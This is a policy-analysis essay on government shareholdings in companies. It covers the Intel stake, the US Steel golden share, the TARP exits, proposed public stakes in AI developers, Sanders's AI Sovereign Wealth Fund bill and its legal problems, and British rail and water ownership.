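Anthropic's board still decides how much of its Public Benefit Fund reaches the public. A company that gives shares to the government loses that discretion, because the government then owns them. Since 2025 the Trump administration has taken shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing companies, often in exchange for federal money that originally came with no claim on ownership, as Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) pointed out. By 1 December 2026 it had shares in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

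### How Intel's grants became shares

Intel designs processors and runs a foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies. It had won federal grants, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip manufacturing in the United States. In August 2025 the Commerce Department agreed to release $8.9 billion of this money in exchange for 433.3 million new shares, a 9.9% stake priced at $20.47 a share (Intel, 2025). Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the agreement, giving the government a paper gain of $1.9 billion (Fortune, 2025).

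Under the deal described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its notice to investors, the government would pay $5.7 billion for 274.6 million shares as soon as practicable. The other 158.7 million shares went into escrow, to be released as Intel received $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips. If some of that money never arrives, for any reason, the government still gets half of the matching shares for nothing and the other half lapse. In return, the department freed Intel from most of its obligations under the main grant contract. The government thus gave up conditions on how Intel used the money in exchange for a share of Intel's future earnings.

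How freely Intel agreed is disputed. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises court papers that WIRED obtained from a shareholder's lawsuit. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned its finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. The board's minutes record that directors found the proposed economic terms unattractive. The directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

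### What could end the Intel stake

The government's Intel shares are ordinary common stock, although early reports called them non-voting. Under the contract, the department must vote for the board's nominees and recommendations unless the law requires otherwise or a proposal would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. So the government has little say over how Intel is run, but it can vote its full stake against any shareholder attempt to unwind the deal.

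The government also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%, and they expire five years after the deal closed, in about August 2030. The warrants make it expensive for Intel to sell its factories, and the cost rises with the share price. By using them, the government would have gained about $1.2 billion at $24.80 a share, or about $8.5 billion at the early November 2026 price of roughly $55, at the expense of the other shareholders.

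Nothing in the filing requires the government to sell its shares or sets a date for doing so. For the first year it could not transfer them at all. Since late August 2026 it has been able to sell those outside escrow, but only through offerings in which a group of banks places them with many investors. This prevents a later administration from selling the whole block to one favoured buyer.

The stake has been very profitable, though its value has fallen since June. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion on 22 June and $24 billion on 6 November. Both figures count all the shares in the agreement, including any still in escrow. The lower figure is still 2.7 times the $8.9 billion the government agreed to release.

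A court or Congress might also end the deal. Intel warned investors that a branch of government could later find it "unauthorized, void or voidable", and that the department can amend the terms on its own to comply with new federal law. Congress could therefore order a sale or change what the department may do with its votes. Intel has no right to buy the government out.

### US Steel and the golden share

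At US Steel the government took control rights without economic rights. Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025 for about $14.9 billion, after President Trump approved the purchase, which President Biden had blocked on national security grounds. As part of the settlement, US Steel issued a golden share, a single share with special veto powers. The share pays no dividend, but the company needs Trump's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shift production abroad, cut promised investment or, with some exceptions, close plants. Once Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments take over these powers.

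The administration soon used them. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, and reportedly dropped the plan after the commerce secretary told its chief executive that the government would block it.

The golden share has no expiry date, and Nippon Steel cannot remove it without the government's agreement. A future administration could give it up with a signature and without paying anyone, but it would have little reason to. The golden share costs nothing to keep and would raise nothing if surrendered, whereas ordinary shares tie up money that a government may want for something else. The golden share is therefore probably more durable than an ordinary shareholding.

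### How the government left General Motors and AIG

Government shareholdings in large US companies have ended before. During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which let the Treasury put money into failing companies in exchange for shares and warrants. According to the Daily Wire, the government's stake in General Motors peaked at 60.8%, and its final loss was $10.5 billion. The Treasury reported a combined gain of $22.7 billion at the insurer AIG, where the Federal Reserve also lent heavily. That figure includes interest and profits on assets as well as the sale of shares.

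| Company | Money put in or committed | Largest stake | Last common shares sold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | $49.5 billion | 60.8% | December 2013 | $10.5 billion loss |
| AIG | About $182 billion | 92% | December 2012 | $22.7 billion gain |
| Intel | $8.9 billion | 9.9% | No sale required | Worth about $24 billion in November 2026 |

The government had said from the start that it wanted to sell its stake in General Motors. President Obama described it as a reluctant shareholder, and the Treasury voted only on a few matters, such as the election of directors. Its wish to exit made it willing to sell at a loss. In December 2012 the Treasury announced that it would sell its remaining shares within 12 to 15 months, although the price was far below what it needed to recover its money. If it had insisted on breaking even, it could have held them for years.

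The Treasury also had buyers for its shares. It sold a large part of its General Motors holding when the company returned to the stock market in November 2010, at $33 a share. GM later bought back another 200 million shares from the Treasury at $27.50, slightly above the market price. The company wanted the government to give up its stake because TARP restricted executives' pay and the nickname "Government Motors" did not help sales.

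The law also had an end date. The Treasury's authority to make new TARP commitments ended in October 2010, which stopped the programme from growing and marked it as an emergency measure. But the Treasury could keep what it had already bought for as long as it liked, so the date did not force any sales.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home loans, are the exception. The government took control of both in September 2008, received warrants to buy 79.9% of their common stock, and still controlled them in 2025. From 2012 the Treasury took nearly all their profits. By 2019 it had received about $300 billion, having put in roughly $190 billion. The state itself benefited from this arrangement and had reasons not to change it, since releasing the companies would have meant giving up that income and deciding who would back a large part of the mortgage market.

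The government could sell its Intel shares as easily as it sold its General Motors shares, but it has not set a date for selling or announced that it wants to. According to Fortune (2026), the administration argues that such stakes can help struggling businesses while possibly earning a return. Trump said of Intel that he "should be a stockbroker". An investor who is pleased with the profit has no obvious time to sell, whereas a rescue ends when the company recovers.

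### From a public wealth fund to a 5% offer

The idea of a public stake in AI companies came partly from the industry. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and in companies using AI, and could pay its returns to US households. Trump confirmed on 5 June that his officials were considering stakes in the leading developers. Deutscher (2026) adds in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that the White House had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them.

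Trump presented the plan as a partnership between the companies and the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, sets Trump's remarks against growing hostility to AI among his own supporters. Reports of Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a compulsory 50% stake had appeared two days earlier, and Trump said the two of them were not so far apart on economics. Even a small stake could be worth a large sum. Axios calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion.

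On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives the range under discussion as 1% to 5%. The talks were at an early stage, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Altman's idea was that each of the leading developers would give 5%, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

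None of the others appears to have accepted his proposal. In mid-July the New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Takes Equity Stakes in Dozens of Firms* (2026), reported that AI executives were "increasingly wondering if they will be next". Anthropic committed the same percentage in October, but to a fund that it owns and controls. No leading AI developer seems to have transferred shares to the government by early December.

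By then the president had turned to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models. On 24 November he told the New York Post that he had thought about asking for a stake and that it was "probably not too late". He had not yet raised it with the company, according to *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The administration is divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in August 2025 that Nvidia did not need financial support (*Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*, Quartz), and he has since warned against the idea again (Charles, 2026, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*). His 2025 argument assumes that a stake is a form of rescue, so it doesn't apply if the purpose is to collect part of the gains.

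### What a public stake would change

A voluntarily donated stake would give the public a share of the gains without expropriating anyone. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, also hope that ownership will give the public a say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They point out that many European and Asian governments own parts of large companies, and they criticise the Trump deals for having had almost no public discussion. The Intel terms would also disappoint them, since a shareholder who must vote with the board has hardly any say.

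At OpenAI's June valuation of $852 billion, 5% would be worth about $43 billion. If OpenAI issued new shares to provide it, every existing shareholder's stake would shrink proportionally. If the OpenAI Foundation still held 26%, its stake would fall to 24.7%, a loss of about $11 billion. The Foundation, a charity whose mission is to benefit all of humanity, would therefore provide about a quarter of the gift to the American public.

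As a claim on profits, 5% is also fairly small. The federal government already taxes company profits at 21%, or $21 of every $100. A 5% stake in the remaining $79 would bring in at most another $3.95, about what Congress would raise by increasing the tax rate to 25%. Shares have an advantage if profits are far off, because the government can sell them before then at a price that reflects what investors expect.

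The tax comparison also helps in assessing the most common criticism, that the government would profit from companies it is supposed to regulate. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this conflict, and CBS News found critics making the same point about the existing stakes. The government already has a much larger interest in corporate profits through tax. But tax applies to OpenAI and its competitors alike, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give officials an incentive to favour it when awarding contracts. Altman's plan for all the leading developers to give 5% would remove most of the incentive to favour one of them over another. Start-ups outside the group would still be at a disadvantage, and the government would still have a direct interest in the value of companies whose models it might need to restrict.

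The government already faces a related conflict where it owns no shares. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* explains that the government lets Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips to China and receives part of the revenue. The national security decision about whether to allow these sales now also determines how much money the Treasury gets.

Critics also fear that a government stake would imply a rescue guarantee. If lenders think the government will not let a company it partly owns fail, they will charge it less interest and watch it less closely. Investors treated Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac this way for years before 2008, although the government owned no shares in them and the law gave them no guarantee. That suggests investors expect a rescue mainly because a company is important, and they may come to expect one for the largest AI developers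 whether or not those companies give the government shares. A 5% stake would somewhat strengthen that expectation.

The most important objection for later choices is that a small gift could forestall a larger claim. Companies that had given 5% could tell Congress that the public already had its share. A donation agreement could also include a promise by the government not to seek more shares or a special tax, much as Intel's agreement released it from most of its earlier obligations. One administration cannot stop a later Congress from legislating, but a company might claim compensation if Congress broke the promise.

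### Whether 5% is easier to increase or to sell

Selling would be much easier. Once OpenAI is listed, officials could sell a $43 billion stake through banks in a few offerings, much as the Treasury did with its General Motors and AIG shares, unless the agreement or a law prevented it. Investors paid nearly three times that amount for Anthropic's shares in November 2026. The officials would need nobody's consent and would receive cash.

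To raise its stake from 5% to 10%, the government would have to persuade OpenAI to give it more shares, buy them from willing sellers or pass a law to take them. At the same valuation, buying the extra 5% would cost $43 billion. The price would be higher if AI had become more profitable, which is when the public would most want a larger share. Any new shares OpenAI issued to pay for data centres would dilute the government's 5%.

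The government may keep its shares even though they are easy to sell. Wilkins and Tucker mention two Republican critics of Trump, Adam Kinzinger and Joe Scarborough, who want the government to privatise the existing stakes. But Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, found progressives already considering how to use the stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election. If each party expects to control the shares in turn, neither has much reason to sell, and the government could hold them for a long time without any law requiring it to. A single administration that was short of money or opposed to state ownership could still sell them.

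The initial agreement could correct much of this. It could include a warrant like the OpenAI Foundation's, which would give the government further shares if the company's value multiplies, without a new negotiation. It could also prevent dilution by giving the government extra shares whenever the company issues new ones. As with a windfall clause, existing shareholders would object less to either term if the government asked for it early.

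Money that a federal agency receives normally goes into the general Treasury, so Congress would have to pass a law to pay households a dividend. That law could also place the shares in a separate fund and require a vote of Congress before any sale. After receiving payments for a few years, households would probably defend the fund. The stake would then be difficult for either the government or the company to end, even though it began as an agreement between one official and one company.

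## Compulsory public ownership: the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund bill

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would compel large AI companies to transfer half of their shares to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for the public. By comparison, OpenAI had discussed donating 5% of its shares.

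The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz worked out the idea in their 2025 article *Sharing the Algorithm*. They argue that AI companies built their models on the public's writing and pictures, mostly without permission. Fast-growing technology companies also report losses for years, so they start paying a tax on profits late. A tax paid in shares would give the public a stake in these companies before they make a profit.

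### What a company would owe

The tax covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, or AI models above a set size. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) reports that it would apply to Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no lower rate for smaller companies, so a company whose AI revenue rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing a 50% stake in itself.

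Companies would have to issue new shares to the fund. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, a critique of the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares that issues another 100 to the fund, halving every existing holder's percentage. The class votes and supermajorities that make other ownership arrangements hard to change would not protect shareholders, because an act of Congress overrides both a company's charter and the Delaware law that governs it.

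The fund would receive half of every class of share. Read literally, the bill would give it a second Class F share at Anthropic, alongside the founders' share, half of the Class T stock that elects most of Anthropic's directors, and half of the Class N shares through which the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. The founders, the trustees and the Foundation could each face a tie in votes they now cast alone, and the bill has no rule for breaking ties.

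When a company later issues shares to investors or employees, it must issue the same number to the fund. This protects the public from dilution, but at a high cost to the earlier private shareholders. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $200 billion, and the company raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is then worth $210 billion, of which the fund holds $105 billion and the new investors hold $10 billion. The earlier private shareholders are left with $95 billion, down from $100 billion, so they lose half as much as the company raised. This would give companies a strong reason to borrow instead.

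A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, far less than the almost two years AT&T took to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982. The tax would fall due at the deadline even if the separation was unfinished. The fund would take shares only in the AI company, which also could not be "held by" anyone in another line of business. If that phrase covers minority stakes, Microsoft would have to give up its shares in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google would have to give up theirs in Anthropic.

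### Who would vote the shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, four from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and three from lists provided by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

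The terms are not staggered, so one president could fill all seven seats at the start, and they would become vacant together five years later. The protection against removal may also be weaker than it looks, because the Supreme Court has recently narrowed Congress's power to shield officials from dismissal.

The bill could give the fund a larger share of board seats than its share of the stock, although Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, describes the two as commensurate. The commission must put as many of its people on each board as its shares allow. In a contested election the candidates with the most votes usually win, so at a company with one class of share, a holder with half of the votes would take every seat unless all the other shareholders turned out and voted together. The fund's directors could pursue worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability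 and solvency even at the company's expense, and shareholders could not sue them for it. A public benefit corporation's duty to balance interests would not restrain them either.

### The payments and the reported ban on selling

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The bill authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average value each year. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. But Congress would still have to vote to appropriate the money, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments.

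The source of the cash for payments is also unclear. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, points out that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares and its stake would shrink. Axios reported that the bill prohibits such sales, but the bill provides only that no distribution "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. Congress could not force a sale by voting for payments, but the text does not expressly stop the commission from choosing to sell.

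Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the professors behind the idea, write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund's stake would be so large that it could sell shares regularly without diluting its influence. That is too optimistic. If the commission sold 5% of its holding every year to cover the payments, a 50% stake would fall to about 30% after ten years. The fund would still be a very large shareholder, but its share of the votes would drop below half with the first sale.

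### Where the bill stands

The bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to Policy Soup's *Impose an excise tax on systemically important AI activity*, and does not appear to have moved since. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

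If Congress passed the bill, President Trump, who prefers smaller, voluntary stakes, could veto it, and an override would need a two-thirds vote in each house. Even under a sympathetic president, supporters would need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, unless they used the special procedure for budget bills. That procedure might allow the tax, but probably not the commission's powers or the forced separation of businesses. A law like this is therefore very unlikely before 2029, and by then OpenAI too will probably have listed its shares.

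### Tax or taking

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax without compensating the taxpayer. Under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, the government can also take private property for public use, but it must pay just compensation, normally the market value. The cost of the bill depends mostly on whether a court would consider it a tax or a taking.

In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), written before the bill's text was out, law professor Ilya Somin argues that the plan is an obvious taking and that calling it a tax doesn't change that. If it did, he says, the government could take over someone's house and call it a tax payable in land-use rights. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking because New York had required a building's owner to give up a small part of the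 roof to a cable box.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that because the company would issue new shares, shareholders would keep all their existing shares and lose only part of their value. They also have a precedent for non-cash taxes, since the Supreme Court in 1929 upheld a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in shells. They consider fungibility the hardest test. A general demand for money, or for something interchangeable with money, is a tax, while a demand for a specific, irreplaceable asset is a taking. Financiers treat listed shares as equivalent to cash, but no court has ruled on whether they pass this test.

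The oyster case is weaker support than it seems. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken raisins from growers by requiring them to set aside part of their crop. The Court distinguished the oyster case partly because wild oysters had belonged to the state. Maryland's oyster packers could also pay in money, an option the bill doesn't give AI companies. Sanders's bill would bring AI closer to the oysters by declaring it "a public resource", but the books and conversations used to train the models mostly belonged to their writers, not to the government.

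According to Glogower (2024), courts are more likely to find a taking when an exaction falls on a particular individual, applies to a particular property or serves a particular public purpose. The fund's money could go to almost any public need, which helps the bill, and the tax applies to a whole category of company, though a small one. But each company must hand over a fixed 50 percent stake, including voting rights. Those rights are probably the biggest problem for the bill's defenders, because an ordinary tax raises money without giving the government a say in choosing directors. A court could well call this a taking, though the law is less settled than Somin suggests.

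Even a genuine tax could fail on other grounds, because the Constitution requires Congress to apportion any "direct" tax among the states by population. Two states with equal populations would have to pay equal totals, even if nearly all the shareholders lived in one of them, which makes such a tax unworkable. Income taxes have been exempt since the Sixteenth Amendment of 1913, and the rule never covered excises, which are taxes on an activity. Sanders's bill labels its tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity", and in 1911 the Supreme Court accepted a similar description of a tax on doing business as a corporation. But Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would resemble a property tax in its economic effect. Brooks and Gamage, in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, see real uncertainty about how the Court would rule on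 wealth taxes generally.

### Seizure by order, and foreign shareholders

A president could not avoid these difficulties by acting alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no such power, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave it to him. Sanders's bill would supply the missing statute, but the government would still have to pay compensation if the levy is a taking.

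Some foreign shareholders could also seek compensation outside the American courts. Investment treaties typically let investors take a government to arbitration for expropriating their assets, and entitle them to the assets' market value just before the expropriation. Singapore's state investor GIC, a shareholder in Anthropic, could probably rely on the US–Singapore trade agreement. Japan's SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, however, has no equivalent right under the 1953 treaty between the United States and Japan, which leaves disputes to the two governments.

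Calling the levy a tax would give the United States limited protection against expropriation claims. Under the Singapore agreement, an investor who claims that a tax is an expropriation must first go to the tax authorities of both countries, and the claim stops if they agree that it isn't one. But a tribunal may examine what a measure does, even if it is called a tax. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of the oil company Yukos after finding that Russia had used tax demands to destroy the company.

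### How the cost of compensation grows

If the levy is a taking, the government owes about half the value of each company on the day it acts. Anthropic's listing shows how quickly that sum can change. Its shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The last three rows assume about 18 billion shares.

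| Point in 2026 | Value of Anthropic | Compensation for half |
|---|---|---|
| May funding round | $965 billion | $483 billion |
| Listing price, $83 | about $1.5 trillion | about $750 billion |
| First trade, $111.50 | about $2 trillion | about $1 trillion |
| First day's close, $97 | about $1.75 trillion | about $875 billion |

The cost of the same half of the company rose by nearly $400 billion in about six months. About $117 billion of the increase in the whole company's value was cash from new investors. The government could not easily lower the price by threatening to take the stake, because courts generally disregard changes in value that the taking itself causes.

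Full compensation would also defeat most of the bill's purpose, as it does when a government buys back a privatized utility. A half stake in all the companies covered would cost $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in a year. If the government borrowed that sum at 4.5%, the interest would be $315 billion a year, leaving $35 billion of the planned $350 billion payout, or about $100 a person. The public would still get the voting rights and any later rise in the value of the shares, but it would also bear any losses. Sanders's promise that the companies, not the government, would bear such losses holds only if the government gets the shares for free.

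### What Alaska kept and what it cut

Even if the levy survived in court, a later Congress could undo it. The closest American test is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which Sanders's bill cites as a model. The fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend.

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The principal may be used only for income-producing investments, so spending it would take another amendment, approved by two thirds of each house of the legislature and then by the voters. The constitution doesn't protect the dividend in this way, because an ordinary law created it. The state paid the first dividend, of $1,000, in 1982.

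For decades, Alaska's dividend looked permanent. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula in the statute guaranteed the full sum. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, holding that the legislature must appropriate the dividend each year and that the governor may veto it like any other spending. According to the findings in the Senate bill, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025.

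The principal thus proved fixed, while the payment remained open to revision. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the fund now holds more than $89 billion. Popular support gave the dividend some protection, since no legislature has abolished it, but did not protect its size.

Sanders's bill repeats the part of Alaska's system that proved weak, by having Congress decide the payments every year. The principal would have no constitutional protection, so a later Congress and president could pass an ordinary law ordering the commission to sell everything. The fund's size would slow a sale more than the law would. Anthropic's public offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and selling $7 trillion of shares would take 86 offerings of that size.

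### Acting before the shares spread

Bearer-Friend and Polcz want Congress to act while it has the opportunity. They warn that this administration or the next could unwind a voluntary stake without consulting the public, whereas a statute would bind every company on the same terms. A statute is harder to undo than a contract between officials and a company, though Alaska's dividend suggests that Bearer-Friend and Polcz overrate how much a statute guarantees. Delay also makes compensation more expensive and spreads the shares among people who paid full price for them, a problem known as the transitional gains trap.

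That argument is strong for OpenAI, whose shares are still in relatively few hands. It is much weaker for Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which have been listed for decades and are long past that early stage. Axios asks whether diluting the shares held by pension funds and retirement accounts would take money from the same people the bill is meant to help.

The bill would also reduce investment, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept, though they expect AI to be profitable enough to attract capital anyway. That expectation needs more support than their article gives, because the matching rule would take half of the value of each new share issue from existing private shareholders, and a start-up's backers would have to plan for losing half their stake once its revenue passed $200 million.

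Policy analysts quoted by The Center Square predicted that companies would move abroad. The bill would still treat a relocated company as American if most of its shares stay with the same owners, or if its managers stay in the United States and it keeps substantial business there. This should deter existing companies from moving only their legal headquarters, but it would do little to stop researchers from starting their next company in London or Toronto. The bill's definition of a taxable company isn't limited to American companies, but Congress has no easy way to make a foreign company issue shares.

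The most serious objection is that seven commissioners would have power over every large AI company in the country. Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, urges the bill's progressive supporters not to create powers they would be unwilling to see Trump use. The American Action Forum adds that representatives with identical goals on competing boards would tend to coordinate, although the bill forbids the commission to coordinate how rivals compete. That ban could also hinder Sanders's goal of letting the public slow AI down, because a company could argue that the commission violated the ban if it used its votes to slow every developer at once.

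The government could control AI developers without owning half of their equity. Avi-Yonah prefers a golden share in each leading developer, like the one at US Steel, because he thinks the regulatory power matters more than the revenue. If a court ordered compensation, the government would probably owe far less for a golden share than for half of the company. Congress could raise revenue separately. In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported on a House proposal to charge major AI companies an excise tax that would rise automatically with unemployment. A later Congress could repeal or raise that tax without buying anyone out.

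## Concessions that expire and assets sold outright: British rail and water, Norwegian hydropower

Buying out half of an AI company would be expensive mainly because its shareholders own it indefinitely. A state can avoid that expense by granting a concession, a time-limited right to run a service or use a resource, and waiting for it to end. In Britain, Conservative governments sold the water companies of England and Wales outright in 1989, but in the mid-1990s gave private operators fixed-term contracts to run passenger train services. The Labour government elected in 2024 is taking those services back, but in 2025 its ministers ruled out nationalizing water, citing a cost of about £100 billion.

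The comparison between rail and water is imperfect because a train operator owns very little. Network Rail, a public body, owns the track, and leasing companies own most of the trains, whereas a water company owns its reservoirs, treatment works and pipes. But rail also allows a comparison between expiring contracts and outright sales within one industry. The leasing companies bought their trains outright in the 1990s, and the government is leaving those trains in private hands.

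### Train contracts that ran out

The *Passenger Railway Services (Public Ownership) Act* became law on 28 November 2024, according to UK Parliament's page on the Act. Until then, the state ran trains only as a last resort, usually after a private operator had failed. Now a public company takes over by default when a contract ends. According to a minister's *Written statement to Parliament*, the transfers should happen in the order the contracts' minimum terms expire, unless an operator loses its contract sooner for a serious breach.

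| Operator | Transfer to public ownership |
|---|---|
| South Western Railway | 25 May 2025 |
| c2c | 20 July 2025 |
| Greater Anglia | 12 October 2025 |
| West Midlands Trains | 1 February 2026 |
| Govia Thameslink Railway | 31 May 2026 |
| Chiltern Railways | 20 September 2026 |
| Great Western Railway | Due 13 December 2026 |
| Avanti West Coast | Due 7 March 2027 |

*Transfer of Chiltern Railways’ services into public ownership* (Department for Transport, 2026) reports that, with Chiltern, the state runs ten of the 14 operators under contract to the central government. Four of the ten were already public before the Act. The department expects to finish the transfers by the end of 2027.

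The private operators received no compensation for losing their lines, because they had no right to run the trains once their contracts ended. The government expects to save about £150 million a year in payments to them, according to Railway News' *UK Government Completes GWR Passenger Transfer Dec 13*. The government doesn't appear to have published the total cost of the transfers themselves, such as legal work. The main drawback is the delay, since the last operator will transfer about three years after the Act passed.

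A later government could reverse the policy just as cheaply, by changing the law and signing new contracts. The campaign group We Own It argues in *Read our letter to Heidi Alexander* that the Railways Bill now before Parliament would let private companies back in. Some private companies never left, because the 2024 Act doesn't cover freight, or passenger companies such as Lumo that run trains without a government contract (Full Fact, *Gov Tracker*, 2026).

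### What it would cost to buy back water

The government sold the water companies on generous terms. It wrote off more than £5 billion of their debts and gave them another £1.6 billion, according to the briefing *UK Water privatisation* (2001). It also priced the shares about 22% below their market price after a week of trading. The companies' licences have no end date, and a government must normally give 25 years' notice to end one. Notice given now would not take effect until 2051, and the government would still have to pay for the pipes.

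Estimates of the cost of buying the companies back range from about £15 billion to about £100 billion. Campaigners for public ownership have used the low figure, which covers only the shareholders' equity recorded in the companies' accounts. In 2018 the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, estimated £90 billion in a study funded by several water companies. Ministers base their figure of £100 billion on the regulatory capital value, the regulator Ofwat's running total of the investment on which companies may earn a return.

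Much of the gap comes from debt. Suppose Ofwat values a company at £10 billion and it owes £7 billion. The shareholders' part is then worth £3 billion. A government that bought the shares would become responsible for the debt, but it wouldn't have to repay the lenders immediately, and customers' bills would go on covering the interest. So someone could honestly put the cost of the same purchase at either £3 billion or £10 billion.

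The valuation matters too, and debt magnifies its effect. If investors would pay 20% more than Ofwat's figure, the company is worth £12 billion and the shareholders' part rises from £3 billion to £5 billion, an increase of two thirds. Replacement cost is much higher still. In a Commons exchange in Hansard, *HC Deb 10 July 1997 vol 297 cc1054-6* (1997), one speaker cited a parliamentary committee's estimate that the industry's assets would cost £138 billion to replace, whereas the government had made £3 billion from the sale. No investor would pay the replacement cost, because water bills don't provide a return on it.

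Parliament would also have some freedom to pay less than the market price, though foreign owners might then bring treaty claims. The £100 billion figure overstates what a government would have to pay, since most of it is debt that would stay in place. But £15 billion is probably too little for the shareholders of healthy companies, who would compare it with the stock market price.

### How the Thames Water crisis changed the price

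Thames Water, the largest of the companies, has been close to insolvency for more than two years. Its shareholders refused to put in more money in March 2024, and its lenders have been negotiating over its future since. On 1 December 2026 they offered to invest £3.5 billion and write off £6.4 billion, about 40% of the company's senior debt, according to Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). A year earlier they had offered to write off about a quarter.

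If lenders accept a 40% loss on debt that ranks ahead of the shares, the existing shares are worth nothing. An estimate that values Thames at Ofwat's full figure, roughly £20 billion, is therefore far too high, though the same method may be about right for financially sound water companies.

The government could take over Thames Water through special administration, an insolvency procedure in which a court appoints someone to keep the water running while creditors wait for their money. EconoTimes' *Thames Water Creditors Face Vote on Requests Linked to Rescue Facility* (2026) describes lawmakers and campaigners debating this in October. The state wouldn't have to pay the shareholders, but it would probably have to fund the company during the administration, and the pipes would still need the same repairs.

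Thames Water's lenders, who include the fund managers Elliott and Silver Point, want to avoid nationalization, according to The News International's *Thames Water creditors pitch $4.58bn equity as final rescue bid* (2026). They have therefore offered the government a golden share, the first in the water industry, which would give ministers a presence at shareholder meetings and the power to enforce the new owners' promises. The British government would gain some control rights without paying for them, as the US government did at US Steel, but in return it would accept private ownership.

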